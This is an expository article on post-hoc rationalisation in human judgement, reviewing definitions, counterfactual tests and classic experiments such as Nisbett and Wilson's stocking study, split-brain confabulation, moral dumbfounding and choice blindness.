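# Post-hoc rationalisation in human judgement, and whether highly rational people are more prone to it

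## What post-hoc rationalisation is and how it can be detected

In post-hoc rationalisation, a person looks for justifications for a conclusion they already favour and sincerely accepts the ones they find, although something irrelevant to the conclusion's truth has biased the search. Psychologists have written about it since the early twentieth century. Philosophers care about it because it threatens the common assumption that the reasons people give for a belief are the reasons they hold it. Researchers disagree about whether intelligent, careful or highly trained people do it less than others or only do it more skilfully.

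Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give an everyday example in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. A newspaper seller accidentally gives a customer, Dana, a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once, and by the time she has walked away she has her reasons for keeping it: a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, a couple of the papers he sold her last week were wet, and nearly everybody keeps the extra anyway. She more or less believes all this. Yet if she had seen another customer keep the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

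The term goes back to Ernest Jones, a British physician and follower of Freud, who presented a paper on rationalisation in everyday life at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in 1908. Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, credited the paper with giving psychoanalysis a valuable concept and "an indispensable term". Jones (1913), in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, a collection for which he revised his earlier work, argued that people feel bound to give a "connected, logical, and continuous account" of themselves and supply a false explanation when the true one would look irrational. He considered using "rationalisations" only for explanations aimed at other people and calling private ones "evasions", but thought one word would probably do for both.

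Two of Jones's examples are still useful. In the first, a man who grew up among Baptists examines the case for the Baptist faith, believes he is being impartial, and finds it overwhelming, while the same arguments fail to persuade a man from a Catholic home. Jones thought the upbringing worked indirectly, by making the arguments seem more reasonable than they otherwise would. In the second, doctors for centuries treated hysteria with foul-smelling drugs such as valerian, on the theory that the womb had wandered about the body and the smell would drive it back. Doctors kept prescribing the drugs after the theory was abandoned, and teachers of neurology, who needed a reason to give their students, now said that valerian was an "antispasmodic".

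Schwitzgebel and Ellis define rationalisation more exactly than Jones does. A person favours a conclusion because of some factor that is poor evidence for it. She then looks for a justification, the same factor biases her search, and the justification she settles on doesn't mention that factor. On this definition people only rationalise beliefs, so to rationalise an action is to rationalise a belief about it, such as that it was permissible, or at least not foolish. The distorting factor need not be selfish. Their second character, Mitchell, is a graduate student who loathes Kant's prose and therefore embraces the first harsh critique he finds, though he doesn't fully understand Kant or the critics.

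### Two counterfactual tests

Nobody can directly observe a distorting factor's influence, so Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests, each based on what would have happened if one thing had been different.

In Test A, we ask whether the person would have stayed about as confident if the justifications had not been available, either by finding another justification or by giving up the attempt to justify. The doctors in the valerian example did stay about as confident. In Test B, we ask whether the person would still have thought those justifications good enough for her level of confidence if she had not favoured the conclusion. Dana would not have, as her verdict on the other customer shows. A yes to Test A and a no to Test B point to rationalisation.

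The tests are meant to be diagnostic, not criterial. Their answers are evidence of rationalisation but don't define it, because someone can rationalise and still get the "innocent" answer to either test. This can happen on Test A because even a strongly motivated reasoner needs a minimally plausible excuse, and may drop the conclusion if she can't find one. Kunda (1990) made this limit part of her account of motivated reasoning, and a group of economists later built a model of choice on it. Kellogg Insight's *Rationalization in Decision Making* (2009) illustrates the model with Dee, who is about to leave work early to celebrate with a friend, telling herself that friendship sometimes matters more than work. Then a colleague calls from hospital, hoping for visitors. Dee's excuse no longer covers a party, since the colleague needs her more. She doesn't want to go to the hospital, so she stays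 at her desk and says that work is pressing. Dee was looking for an excuse to do what she liked, yet she gave up the plan once the excuse failed.

Test B can miss a case for a different reason. A habitual rationaliser will sometimes find an excellent argument that would have convinced her even with nothing at stake, although her search was biased. False alarms also occur. Someone who cites a single study to show that smoking causes lung cancer would be just as sure without it, because hundreds of others support the same conclusion, but he is not rationalising. Some cases are borderline. A person whose preference makes him slightly more confident than he should be differs from Dana, but Schwitzgebel and Ellis see no sharp line between the two.

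The tests are hard to apply to a single person, since no one can rerun Dana's afternoon. They are easier to apply to groups, because an experimenter can vary the reason or the stakes and see whether the judgements change.

Dahl and colleagues (2018) did the former, in a study described in a commentary on Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020). They asked adolescents and adults about pushing one person to his death to save five others. In their first study, 81% said it would be wrong, and nearly half of those explained that the victim had no involvement in the situation. In the second study, the person to be pushed had himself tried to kill the five, and the share who called it wrong fell to 27%. So the stated reason seems to have influenced people's judgements, which is what Test A is meant to detect. But the share fell by 54 points, while only about 40% of the first group had given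 that reason. Either the victim's lack of involvement also influenced people who never mentioned it, or a would-be murderer differs from a bystander in more ways than involvement.

An experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002), which Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, comes closer to Test B. Participants judged college applications, some with high admissions-test scores and mediocre school records, others the reverse. Photographs showed whether each applicant was Black or White. Participants then rated how much each kind of qualification should count. Those who had scored high on an earlier measure of prejudice tended to give more weight to whichever qualification was weaker for the Black applicant, while those low in prejudice did not. It is hard to explain this change in weighting as an honest view about admissions. But because this is a group result, it can't be used to identify which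 participants were rationalising.

### Cause, bias and truth

Discussions of rationalisation often treat three separate problems as one: a stated reason that did not cause the belief or choice, a biased search for reasons, and a wrong conclusion. Any one of these can occur without the others.

In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2017) imagines shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. Sylvia takes the pair on the right because it looks brightest to her. When she gives that reason, she is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Roberto takes the same pair because of its position on the table, without realising that position influenced him. He also says it was the brightest, so he is wrong about both the stockings and his reason for choosing them. An observer could not tell from their answers which of them was mistaken about their reason.

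Dana later sees a man named Julio keep extra change at a café and reasons that, since it was all right for her, it is all right for him. Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not count this as rationalisation, because the reason she would give is her real one and the inference is fair. But her belief that it was all right for her came from an old rationalisation, and her conclusion about Julio is no better than that belief. The reverse also happens, in what Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting. Someone starts with a biased opinion, looks into the matter, and is lucky enough to find fully adequate grounds, which the opinion rests on from then on.

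An experiment can therefore show that people misdescribe the causes of their choices without showing that their search was biased, and a biased search may still reach the truth. In an argument, the most important question is whether the reason a person gives is the real basis of her belief. Ellis and Schwitzgebel, in a reply to Cushman, point out that if it is not, refuting it achieves little, because she will find another reason and the real basis will never be examined. They also warn that quickly assuming one's opponents are rationalising is a convenient way to avoid listening to them.

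### Lying, confabulation and honest afterthought

Under Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, someone who rationalises must accept the reason they give, at least weakly and for the moment. This excludes deliberate lies, however self-serving, because a liar knows the reason is false.

Confabulation means giving a false account of why one did or chose something, without knowing that it is false. Doctors first used the word for patients with memory disorders. Bortolotti describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage and says he has been married for four months, when he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he can already have four children, he says they were adopted. He is filling a gap with something plausible, without meaning to deceive anyone. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation as an ill-grounded account, since a person can happen to guess the true cause of a choice, but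 she grants that most cases also involve falsehood.

Healthy people also confabulate, even without a motive. Roberto, for example, gains nothing by believing that he chose for brightness. *Confabulation and conversation* (2017) attributes this to a general "drive for causal understanding" in human thinking, and holds that brain damage merely gives that drive strange material to explain. Confabulation and rationalisation can also overlap. In Bortolotti's example, a company director passes over a candidate because of an implicit racial bias, but sincerely and wrongly explains that the other applicant had more experience. Her account of the decision is false, and if the bias also influenced her search for a justification, she has rationalised as well as confabulated.

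Motivated reasoning and myside bias are both wider phenomena than post-hoc rationalisation. Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) contrasts that wish with the wish to be accurate, which leads people to use the methods they think most appropriate instead of those most likely to give the answer they want. Myside bias is searching for, producing or judging evidence in a way that favours one's own prior opinion. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) uses the term in much this way. Myside bias requires no wish to reach a particular conclusion, and the prior opinion may be sound. Suppose, to take an example from Schwitzgebel and Ellis, that an ice cream manufacturers' group publishes a study in which eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to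 life. A sensible reader looks for the flaw and accepts on fairly light evidence that she has found it. She favours one side from the start, but she has good grounds for doing so and is not rationalising. Tests of myside bias can pick up readers like her as well as readers like Mitchell.

Much reasoning after the fact is harmless in the same way. A person may be rightly certain that it is wrong to kill someone for her organs, even to save five others, and only later look for the argument that explains why. Mathematical intuition can work like this too. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten is the tempting answer. Wim De Neys, in another commentary on Cushman, reports that when experimenters demand an instant answer and allow reflection afterwards, good reasoners often have the right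 answer from the start but cannot say why it is right until they reflect. De Neys calls their later thinking rationalisation, but it does not meet Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, because nothing irrelevant to the truth is steering it.

Cushman uses the word more broadly, to cover any case in which people act and then construct the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, often adopting them. He thinks this is useful on average, because instincts, habits and social norms carry information that people can bring into their reasoning by treating the behaviour as if it had been reasoned. Ellis and Schwitzgebel reply that his definition leaves out cases like Dana's, in which the thinking comes before the act and makes it seem permissible, and that it overlooks the distortion for which rationalisation is usually criticised. Their objection is persuasive where the concern is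 bias, because saying that clever people rationalise more would not be a criticism if rationalising were only a way of learning from one's own habits.

### What "highly rational" and "more prone" can mean

"Highly rational" covers at least three different traits. The first is cognitive ability, which is what a person can do when trying. Intelligence tests measure it broadly, and numeracy tests measure one part of it, the ability to understand and use numbers such as proportions and probabilities. The second is thinking disposition, which is what a person tends to do unprompted. It includes cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and override a tempting first answer, usually measured with puzzles like the bat and ball. The third is training or expertise in a field such as statistics, law or philosophy. A person can have one of these traits without the others. *What intelligence tests miss*,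 published by the British Psychological Society, reports that many tests of rational thinking are surprisingly independent of cognitive ability among university students, so a finding about one trait should not be treated as a finding about the others.

"More prone" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a person is more biased, so that what she wants or already thinks pulls her further from a fair reading of the evidence. It can mean that she is equally biased but better at defending her conclusions, with a new argument ready when the old one fails. Schwitzgebel and Ellis, who suspect that philosophers are no safer than anyone else, remark that an ethicist who wanted to steal a library book could find a plausible-looking excuse in half a dozen moral theories. Or it can mean that she is more confident of her own objectivity. People generally see bias in others more readily than in themselves,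 which psychologists call the bias blind spot, and someone who inspects her own reasoning and finds nothing wrong may become more confident in it. An expert who is no more biased than a beginner could still be more prone in the second or third sense, and so be much harder to argue with.

Most experiments on ability concern the size of the bias. Suppose, for example, that people with firm views on some policy read tables of data about its effects. The data are congenial when the correct reading supports the reader's side, and uncongenial when it contradicts it. The congeniality gap is the percentage of correct readings on congenial data minus the percentage on uncongenial data. The figures below are invented.

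| Readers | Correct on congenial data | Correct on uncongenial data | Congeniality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| High ability, gap unchanged | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| High ability, gap wider | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

If able readers score 75% when the answer is welcome and 65% when it is unwelcome, they are biased, but they have the same 10-point gap as other readers because ability has raised both scores by 25 points. If they score 75% and 45%, ability has raised the first score by 25 points but the second by only 5, and their gap is 30 points, 20 more than other readers'. Only this second pattern shows that ability increases bias. A study of able readers alone could not show this, however large their gap, because it would have no other group's gap for comparison.

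Nobody in the example has given a reason for their answer, so even the wider gap would be evidence only about biased reading, not about whether people know why they believe what they do. Part of a gap may also come from readers who, like the ice cream sceptic, have good grounds for doubting an unwelcome result. And the able readers with the 30-point gap are more biased than the others but make fewer mistakes, even on uncongenial data, where they are right 45% of the time against 40%.

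## Experiments on invented reasons, 1931 to 2012

### Early studies of problem solving

In 1931, the American psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lay around the room, and people easily found solutions such as lengthening one of the cords. After each solution, Maier told them to find a different one. A much harder solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other cord. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered around the room. They typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

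Maier then asked the participants how the idea had come to them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quote typical answers, such as "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor described thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

Even that third may not have remembered what helped them. Maier showed some people a hint he had found to be useless, a weight twirled on a cord, before he gave them the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. A twirling weight resembles the solution, so it is easy to credit. People who correctly named the moving cord could also have been picking the most plausible cause they had seen, rather than remembering what helped. Still, this was a single spatial puzzle,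 and people may find that kind of thinking unusually hard to put into words. The professor's expertise in psychology produced a more elaborate answer that also left out the hint, but one person is too few to support a conclusion about experts.

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised a problem whose logic experimenters could control more closely. In his selection task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible faces are A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 could break the rule. Most people choose only the A, or the A and the 3.

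Wason first thought that people were trying to confirm the rule, and their written explanations supported this. They said they had turned the A to look for a 3, and the 3 to look for an A, because that would make the rule true. But Evans, in *Deductive Reasoning*, describes what happened with negative rules, such as one saying that a card with a G on one side does *not* have a 4 on the other. Most people choose the G and the 4. This time they are right, since a G with a 4 would break the rule, and they explain that they were trying to prove the rule false.

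Evans attributes these choices to matching bias, a tendency to choose whichever cards the rule names, whether or not it contains a "not". The bias leads to a mistake in one version of the task and to the correct answer in the other, and people's explanations change to fit their choices. From the explanations alone, people would seem to understand the logic of disproof in one version but not in the other. Evans and Wason suggested in 1975 that people chose the cards unconsciously and used conscious reasoning only to justify the choice. Evans now accepts that conscious reasoning also affects which cards people choose, and that on other tasks it can solve the problem instead of just defending an intuition.

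In *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task*, Evans and Wason (1976) gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, even when it was wrong, and were generally very confident in those reasons.

The experimenter had told these people that the answer was correct, however, and it is sensible to look for the logic behind an answer from someone who should know. They were also not explaining a choice of their own. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people reach their own conclusions. It is better evidence about the value of a justification. If people can find a convincing reason for almost any answer, then finding one is little evidence that the answer is right.

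### Nisbett and Wilson's review

By the 1970s several cognitive psychologists had suggested, based mainly on perception and memory, that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the process. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name gives it at once, but if asked how she remembered it, she can only say that it came to her. She will readily explain, though, why she took a job or dislikes a colleague. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, then at the University of Michigan, set out to find where such explanations come from.

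Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they did or felt something, they answer by judging what would be a plausible cause. A person who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why anyone enjoys parties, and then checked that her worst enemies weren't there. People get the theories behind these judgements largely from a shared culture. The theories are often true, so people are often right about themselves. But Nisbett and Wilson held that even a correct answer of this kind does not come from observing one's own mind.

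Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence came from a failed experiment. They had set up tables of clothing in shops, presented as a consumer survey, hoping to influence passers-by with the smell of the garments. The smell made no difference. In one study 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both, people favoured the item furthest to the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

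Nisbett and Wilson guessed that position mattered because shoppers habitually looked at everything before they settled, which favoured whatever they saw last. If the last pair looked sheerer to a shopper because she saw it last, then she gave her real reason when she cited its sheerness, as Bortolotti's Sylvia did with hers, even though position caused that reason. The experiment could not distinguish shoppers like her from those who made up that reason afterwards.

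In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs, although nearly everyone could still recall them. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said that the words had probably influenced them. But these reports did not match the actual influence, since nobody reported an effect for some of the answers, while for another more than twice as many students reported an effect as were affected.

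Those figures also make it hard to call any one student wrong. If 10% name Tide without the word pair and 20% name it with the pair, then about half the students who named it after seeing the pair would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could be correct. Nisbett and Wilson similarly conceded that the factors they varied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for an answer, so participants could be right to name something else as more important. They also admitted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

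The clearest reversal of cause and effect came from *The Halo Effect* (1977), a separate paper in which Nisbett and Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The man and his accent were the same in both films, so the difference must have come from how he behaved. Yet students who saw the cold version said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less, and denied that their dislike had affected how they judged those things.

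People also reported influences that did not exist. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the story, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched a documentary. The noise did not affect their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one. When the picture was out of focus instead, most students correctly said this had made no difference.

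Relying on a theory about what usually affects people explains both why they miss real influences and why they report imaginary ones. Inattention would explain only the missed influences. People report that noise made them dislike a film because that is plausible, and they overlook the position of stockings on a table because it seems an unlikely reason to think them well made.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which limits what we can infer about ordinary life from the error rates they found. They qualified this by admitting that they were poor at choosing such situations. Most of the factors they expected to influence participants had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence them. In general, their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' explanations.

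### The outside observer as a control

Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with outside observers who had only a description of the situation, because the accuracy of a person's explanation does not by itself show whether she has any knowledge of her own mind. If observers guess the causes of a judgement as accurately as the people who made it, those people have shown no special knowledge. The comparison makes introspective access testable by defining it as knowledge of one's own mental processes that an observer with the same information would lack.

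They used the comparison in an experiment with Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how much each factor had affected each judgement. Other women, who had not seen any file, answered general questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect them.

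The experimenters knew the true effect of each fact because they could compare readers who received it with readers who did not. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in pattern, and 0 means none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
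| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Readers were very accurate about why they had thought the applicant intelligent, presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. But observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the true effects. On the other judgements, readers and observers made similar errors. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories, and that a correct report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess.

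Nisbett and Wilson applied the same argument to experts. Earlier studies had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to different facts when making a diagnosis or assessing a share, and had then worked out the real weights from their decisions. The stated weights matched the real ones to some extent, but poorly. Even so, Nisbett and Wilson knew of few other cases in which people described the influences on their judgement at all accurately. They attributed this accuracy to training. A clinician has been taught which test scores indicate severe illness, so she could probably list the proper weights before seeing any patients. To show that she knows how she herself decides, and not just how clinicians are supposed to decide, her account of her own decisions would have to predict them better than her account of a colleague's decisions would.

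If this argument is right, training can make people's explanations more accurate without giving them more insight into their own thinking. It would help most when experts follow the rules they were taught, but could mislead when they depart from them, because they would still think of the textbook reason.

### Objections, 1978 to 1980

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position so that no evidence could refute it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts about themselves, such as what they were attending to, what they intended, and how they have reacted in the past. If someone explained her behaviour better than an observer could, they would credit these facts and not any knowledge of the mental process itself. Smith and Miller also complained that the processes people supposedly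 could not report had never been defined. Without an independent account of where the private facts end and the process begins, any successful report could be explained in this way.

They also objected to how Nisbett and Wilson understood causes. In the stocking study, the effect of position appears only across the choices of many shoppers. Each shopper saw one table once, so she could not have learned from her own experience that people in her place favour the right-hand side, however well she knew her own mind. She might have known what she noticed and thought as she looked at the stockings, but nobody tested whether her account of that was accurate.

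Part of the case rested on experiments in which people had denied the thought process that psychologists believed explained their behaviour. In one, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. The experimenter first gave some of them a dummy pill and warned that it would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that the shocks themselves produce. These participants tolerated four times as much current, supposedly because they blamed their symptoms on the pill, but only 3 of the 12 said they had thought this. In a typical answer, one man said he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants found it interesting and thought it was probably true of many other people.

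The participants may have been right and the theory wrong. Smith and Miller observed that participants' reports did not support attribution theory, on which such experiments were based, and that this would not be a problem for the theory if the reports were worthless. Nisbett and Wilson had foreseen this problem and answered that the instructions must have changed behaviour somehow, yet participants did not mention them at all. This reply defends the claim that people overlook an influence, but it does not support any particular account of what was going on in their minds.

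Smith and Miller's most concrete objection was that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the Bellows experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. The original analysis was weak. Each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact in the file. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.14 therefore runs from about −0.85 to 0.91, so the result is compatible with almost any degree of accuracy in the readers' reports. Averaging can also hide accurate reports by individuals. If the spilled coffee annoyed one reader and charmed another, and each knew it, both their reactions and their reports would cancel out in the averages.

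Smith and Miller recommended asking under what conditions people have access to their thinking, instead of whether they have it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie-Mellon University, gave the most influential answer in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They treated a spoken report as the output of a mental process that itself needed explaining. In their model, people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory, the small store of what a person has in mind at the moment. Such reports should be reliable, but reports about something a person never attended to should be unreliable, because the person has to infer an answer instead of remembering one.

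The model accounts for most of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected. A shopper who paid no attention to the position of the stockings had no memory of it to report. By contrast, a person multiplying 24 by 6 in her head might report steps she has in mind, such as "six twenties are a hundred and twenty, six fours are twenty-four". The timing of the question also matters. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people would forget what had influenced them and rely on theory instead.

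The two sides disagreed less about the experiments than about how to interpret such steps. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They regarded the uncle's name as an intermediate result and the process that produced it as still hidden. They were right, but for many purposes the intermediate results are what one wants to know. Someone checking a calculation needs to see the hundred and twenty and the twenty-four, not to know how the brain retrieved them.

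### The split-brain "interpreter"

In healthy people, it is difficult to prove that the part of the mind giving an explanation lacked the relevant information. The American neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied patients in whom they could control what information that part received. Surgeons had cut the patients' corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, much of the information that reached one hemisphere no longer crossed to the other.

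Their best-known experiment, described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978), involved a teenage boy known as P.S. It relied on the fact that each hemisphere of the brain first receives what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. An experimenter can therefore send a picture to just one hemisphere by showing it on one side, too briefly for the eyes to move. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

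P.S. looked at the centre of a screen while two pictures flashed up together. His left hemisphere received a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere received a snow scene. From a set of picture cards in plain view, he then pointed to those that went with what he had seen. His right hand, mainly controlled by the left hemisphere, pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand, mainly controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow.

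The experimenters then asked him why he had picked them. P.S. said that the chicken went with the claw and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that produced this answer had seen the claw and the left hand pointing to a shovel, but it had no information about the snow. P.S. constructed a reason that fitted what it had seen and stated it as fact.

Gazzaniga later named the system responsible "the interpreter" and argued that everyone has one. On his view, the left hemisphere continually explains behaviour that begins elsewhere in the brain, and the operation only makes its mistakes visible. This fits well with Nisbett and Wilson's results with observers, because when P.S. explained why his left hand had pointed at a shovel, he was in much the same position as someone trying to explain why another person had done so.

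The experiment's strength is that the experimenters knew what caused the choice and knew that this information had not reached the speaking hemisphere. Surveys of shoppers do not offer that certainty. The experiment's weakness is that other people do not have this gap in information. With an intact corpus callosum, P.S. would have known about the snow and could have said so. There are also few such patients, their brains may have reorganised during years of severe epilepsy, and P.S. had an unusual amount of language in his right hemisphere. The experiment shows that a human brain can produce a sincere, fluent and false reason when the true one is unavailable, but studies of patients cannot establish how often the true reason is unavailable to a healthy person.

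### Moral dumbfounding

In the late 1990s Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist then at the University of Virginia, asked whether people also invent reasons for their moral convictions, which matter more to them than choices about shovels or stockings. Many moral psychologists at the time assumed that people reach moral judgements by reasoning, and studied moral development by examining the reasons people gave.

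Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed a small group of undergraduates in a study they wrote up in 2000 but did not publish in a journal. In the best-known story from the study, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister travelling together on holiday, decide to sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, and agree not to do it again. They keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another story, a woman who works in a laboratory cooks and eats a piece of human flesh from a body due for disposal. For comparison, the students also discussed whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a standard dilemma with obvious reasons on both sides.

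The interviewer politely challenged every reason. If a student said Julie might have a deformed child, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If the student said the two would suffer emotionally, the interviewer pointed out that in the story they did not. Many students abandoned one reason after another but kept their judgement, and some finally said they could not explain why the act was wrong but simply knew that it was. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. It was much less common in the discussion of the stolen drug.

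These students stayed confident when their justifications were no longer available, so by Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test A, their judgement does not seem to have depended on those justifications. That alone does not make the judgement a rationalisation, since a sound conviction can also come before its reasons. The students may also still have had reasons. A student may not believe that a brother and sister could do this without harm, despite the story's premise, or may think it wrong to take the risk even if all turns out well. The interviewer's rebuttals would not answer either of these reasons.

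Haidt built a general theory on such cases in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In his social intuitionist model, an event triggers an intuition, a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, without the person being aware of any steps leading to it. The moral judgement follows from this intuition. People usually start reasoning only afterwards, when they need to defend the judgement to someone else, and they reason more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth.

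In the model, reasoning has some influence, mostly between people. One person's arguments can trigger new intuitions in another, and so can simply knowing that friends have taken a side. People can also change their own minds, by reasoning to a conclusion against their intuition or by imagining the situation from someone else's point of view until a new intuition appears. Haidt thought that reasoning against an intuition was rare, and most likely when the intuition was weak and the person had plenty of spare mental capacity.

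He made a partial exception for philosophers, whose training teaches them to follow an argument even to disturbing conclusions. His interviews could not support this prediction, because they did not compare philosophers with other people. It also conflicts with Schwitzgebel and Ellis's suspicion that philosophers are no less prone to rationalisation than anyone else.

### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden took a more direct approach by asking people to explain choices they had not made. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) describes the procedure. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15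 cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. After the other swaps, they explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. Johansson and Hall called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

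The 13% is a share of swaps, not of people. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar rate in a Singapore version of the experiment, where participants noticed 27 of 160 swaps immediately. But 12 of the 32 participants noticed at least one swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned a problem when a questionnaire later asked whether there had been any. Some of those later 12 could have been guessing, and others could have noticed something earlier but been too polite or too unsure to say so. Taya and colleagues had expected people who rely on intuition to miss more swaps, but scores on a cognitive reflection test did not predict who noticed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

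Johansson and his colleagues then compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones and found no significant difference in content. They suggested that people might be inventing their reasons in both cases, but the comparison does not establish this. A person who chose a face for its smile and remembers doing so may describe the smile in the same tone as someone who has been handed the wrong photograph and is describing what she sees. Some reasons could therefore be remembered even if a listener cannot tell them from invented ones.

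It is reasonable to explain a choice that one appears to have made. When someone points to a photograph and the person who saw her point hands her one, she has good evidence that it is the one she chose, even if a card trick has swapped it for another. Her explanation is then confabulation, but it need not be post-hoc rationalisation, since she may have no stake in the choice. Sagana and colleagues found signs that the original judgement often survives such tricks. When they secretly altered people's ratings of faces by three points and later asked for the original ratings, people gave the altered figure in only about 3% of cases.

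Faces seen for a few seconds are easy to confuse, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the trick on moral opinions in 2012. They stopped 160 people and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements in a two-page survey on a clipboard. Some people rated general moral principles, and others rated statements about current issues. When a participant turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard lifted off part of the first sheet and uncovered a new version in which two of the statements were reversed. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had agreed that something was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was permissible.

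The experimenters asked participants to read out some of the statements and explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued clearly for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes before. This is harder to dismiss than a mistake about faces, because people usually have reasons for a moral opinion, and here they gave reasons for the opposite one without apparent discomfort. However, the experimenters could detect only whether participants objected, and a person who misreads a reworded sentence or had no firm view will not object either.

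People can also misremember their own opinions without any trick. In a 1973 study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' views on bussing children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the issue in groups of three who agreed with one another, plus a fourth student whom the experimenters had secretly prepared to argue the other side. Most of those who had favoured bussing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. Those who had favoured bussing recalled, on average, having opposed it, and nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their answers well.

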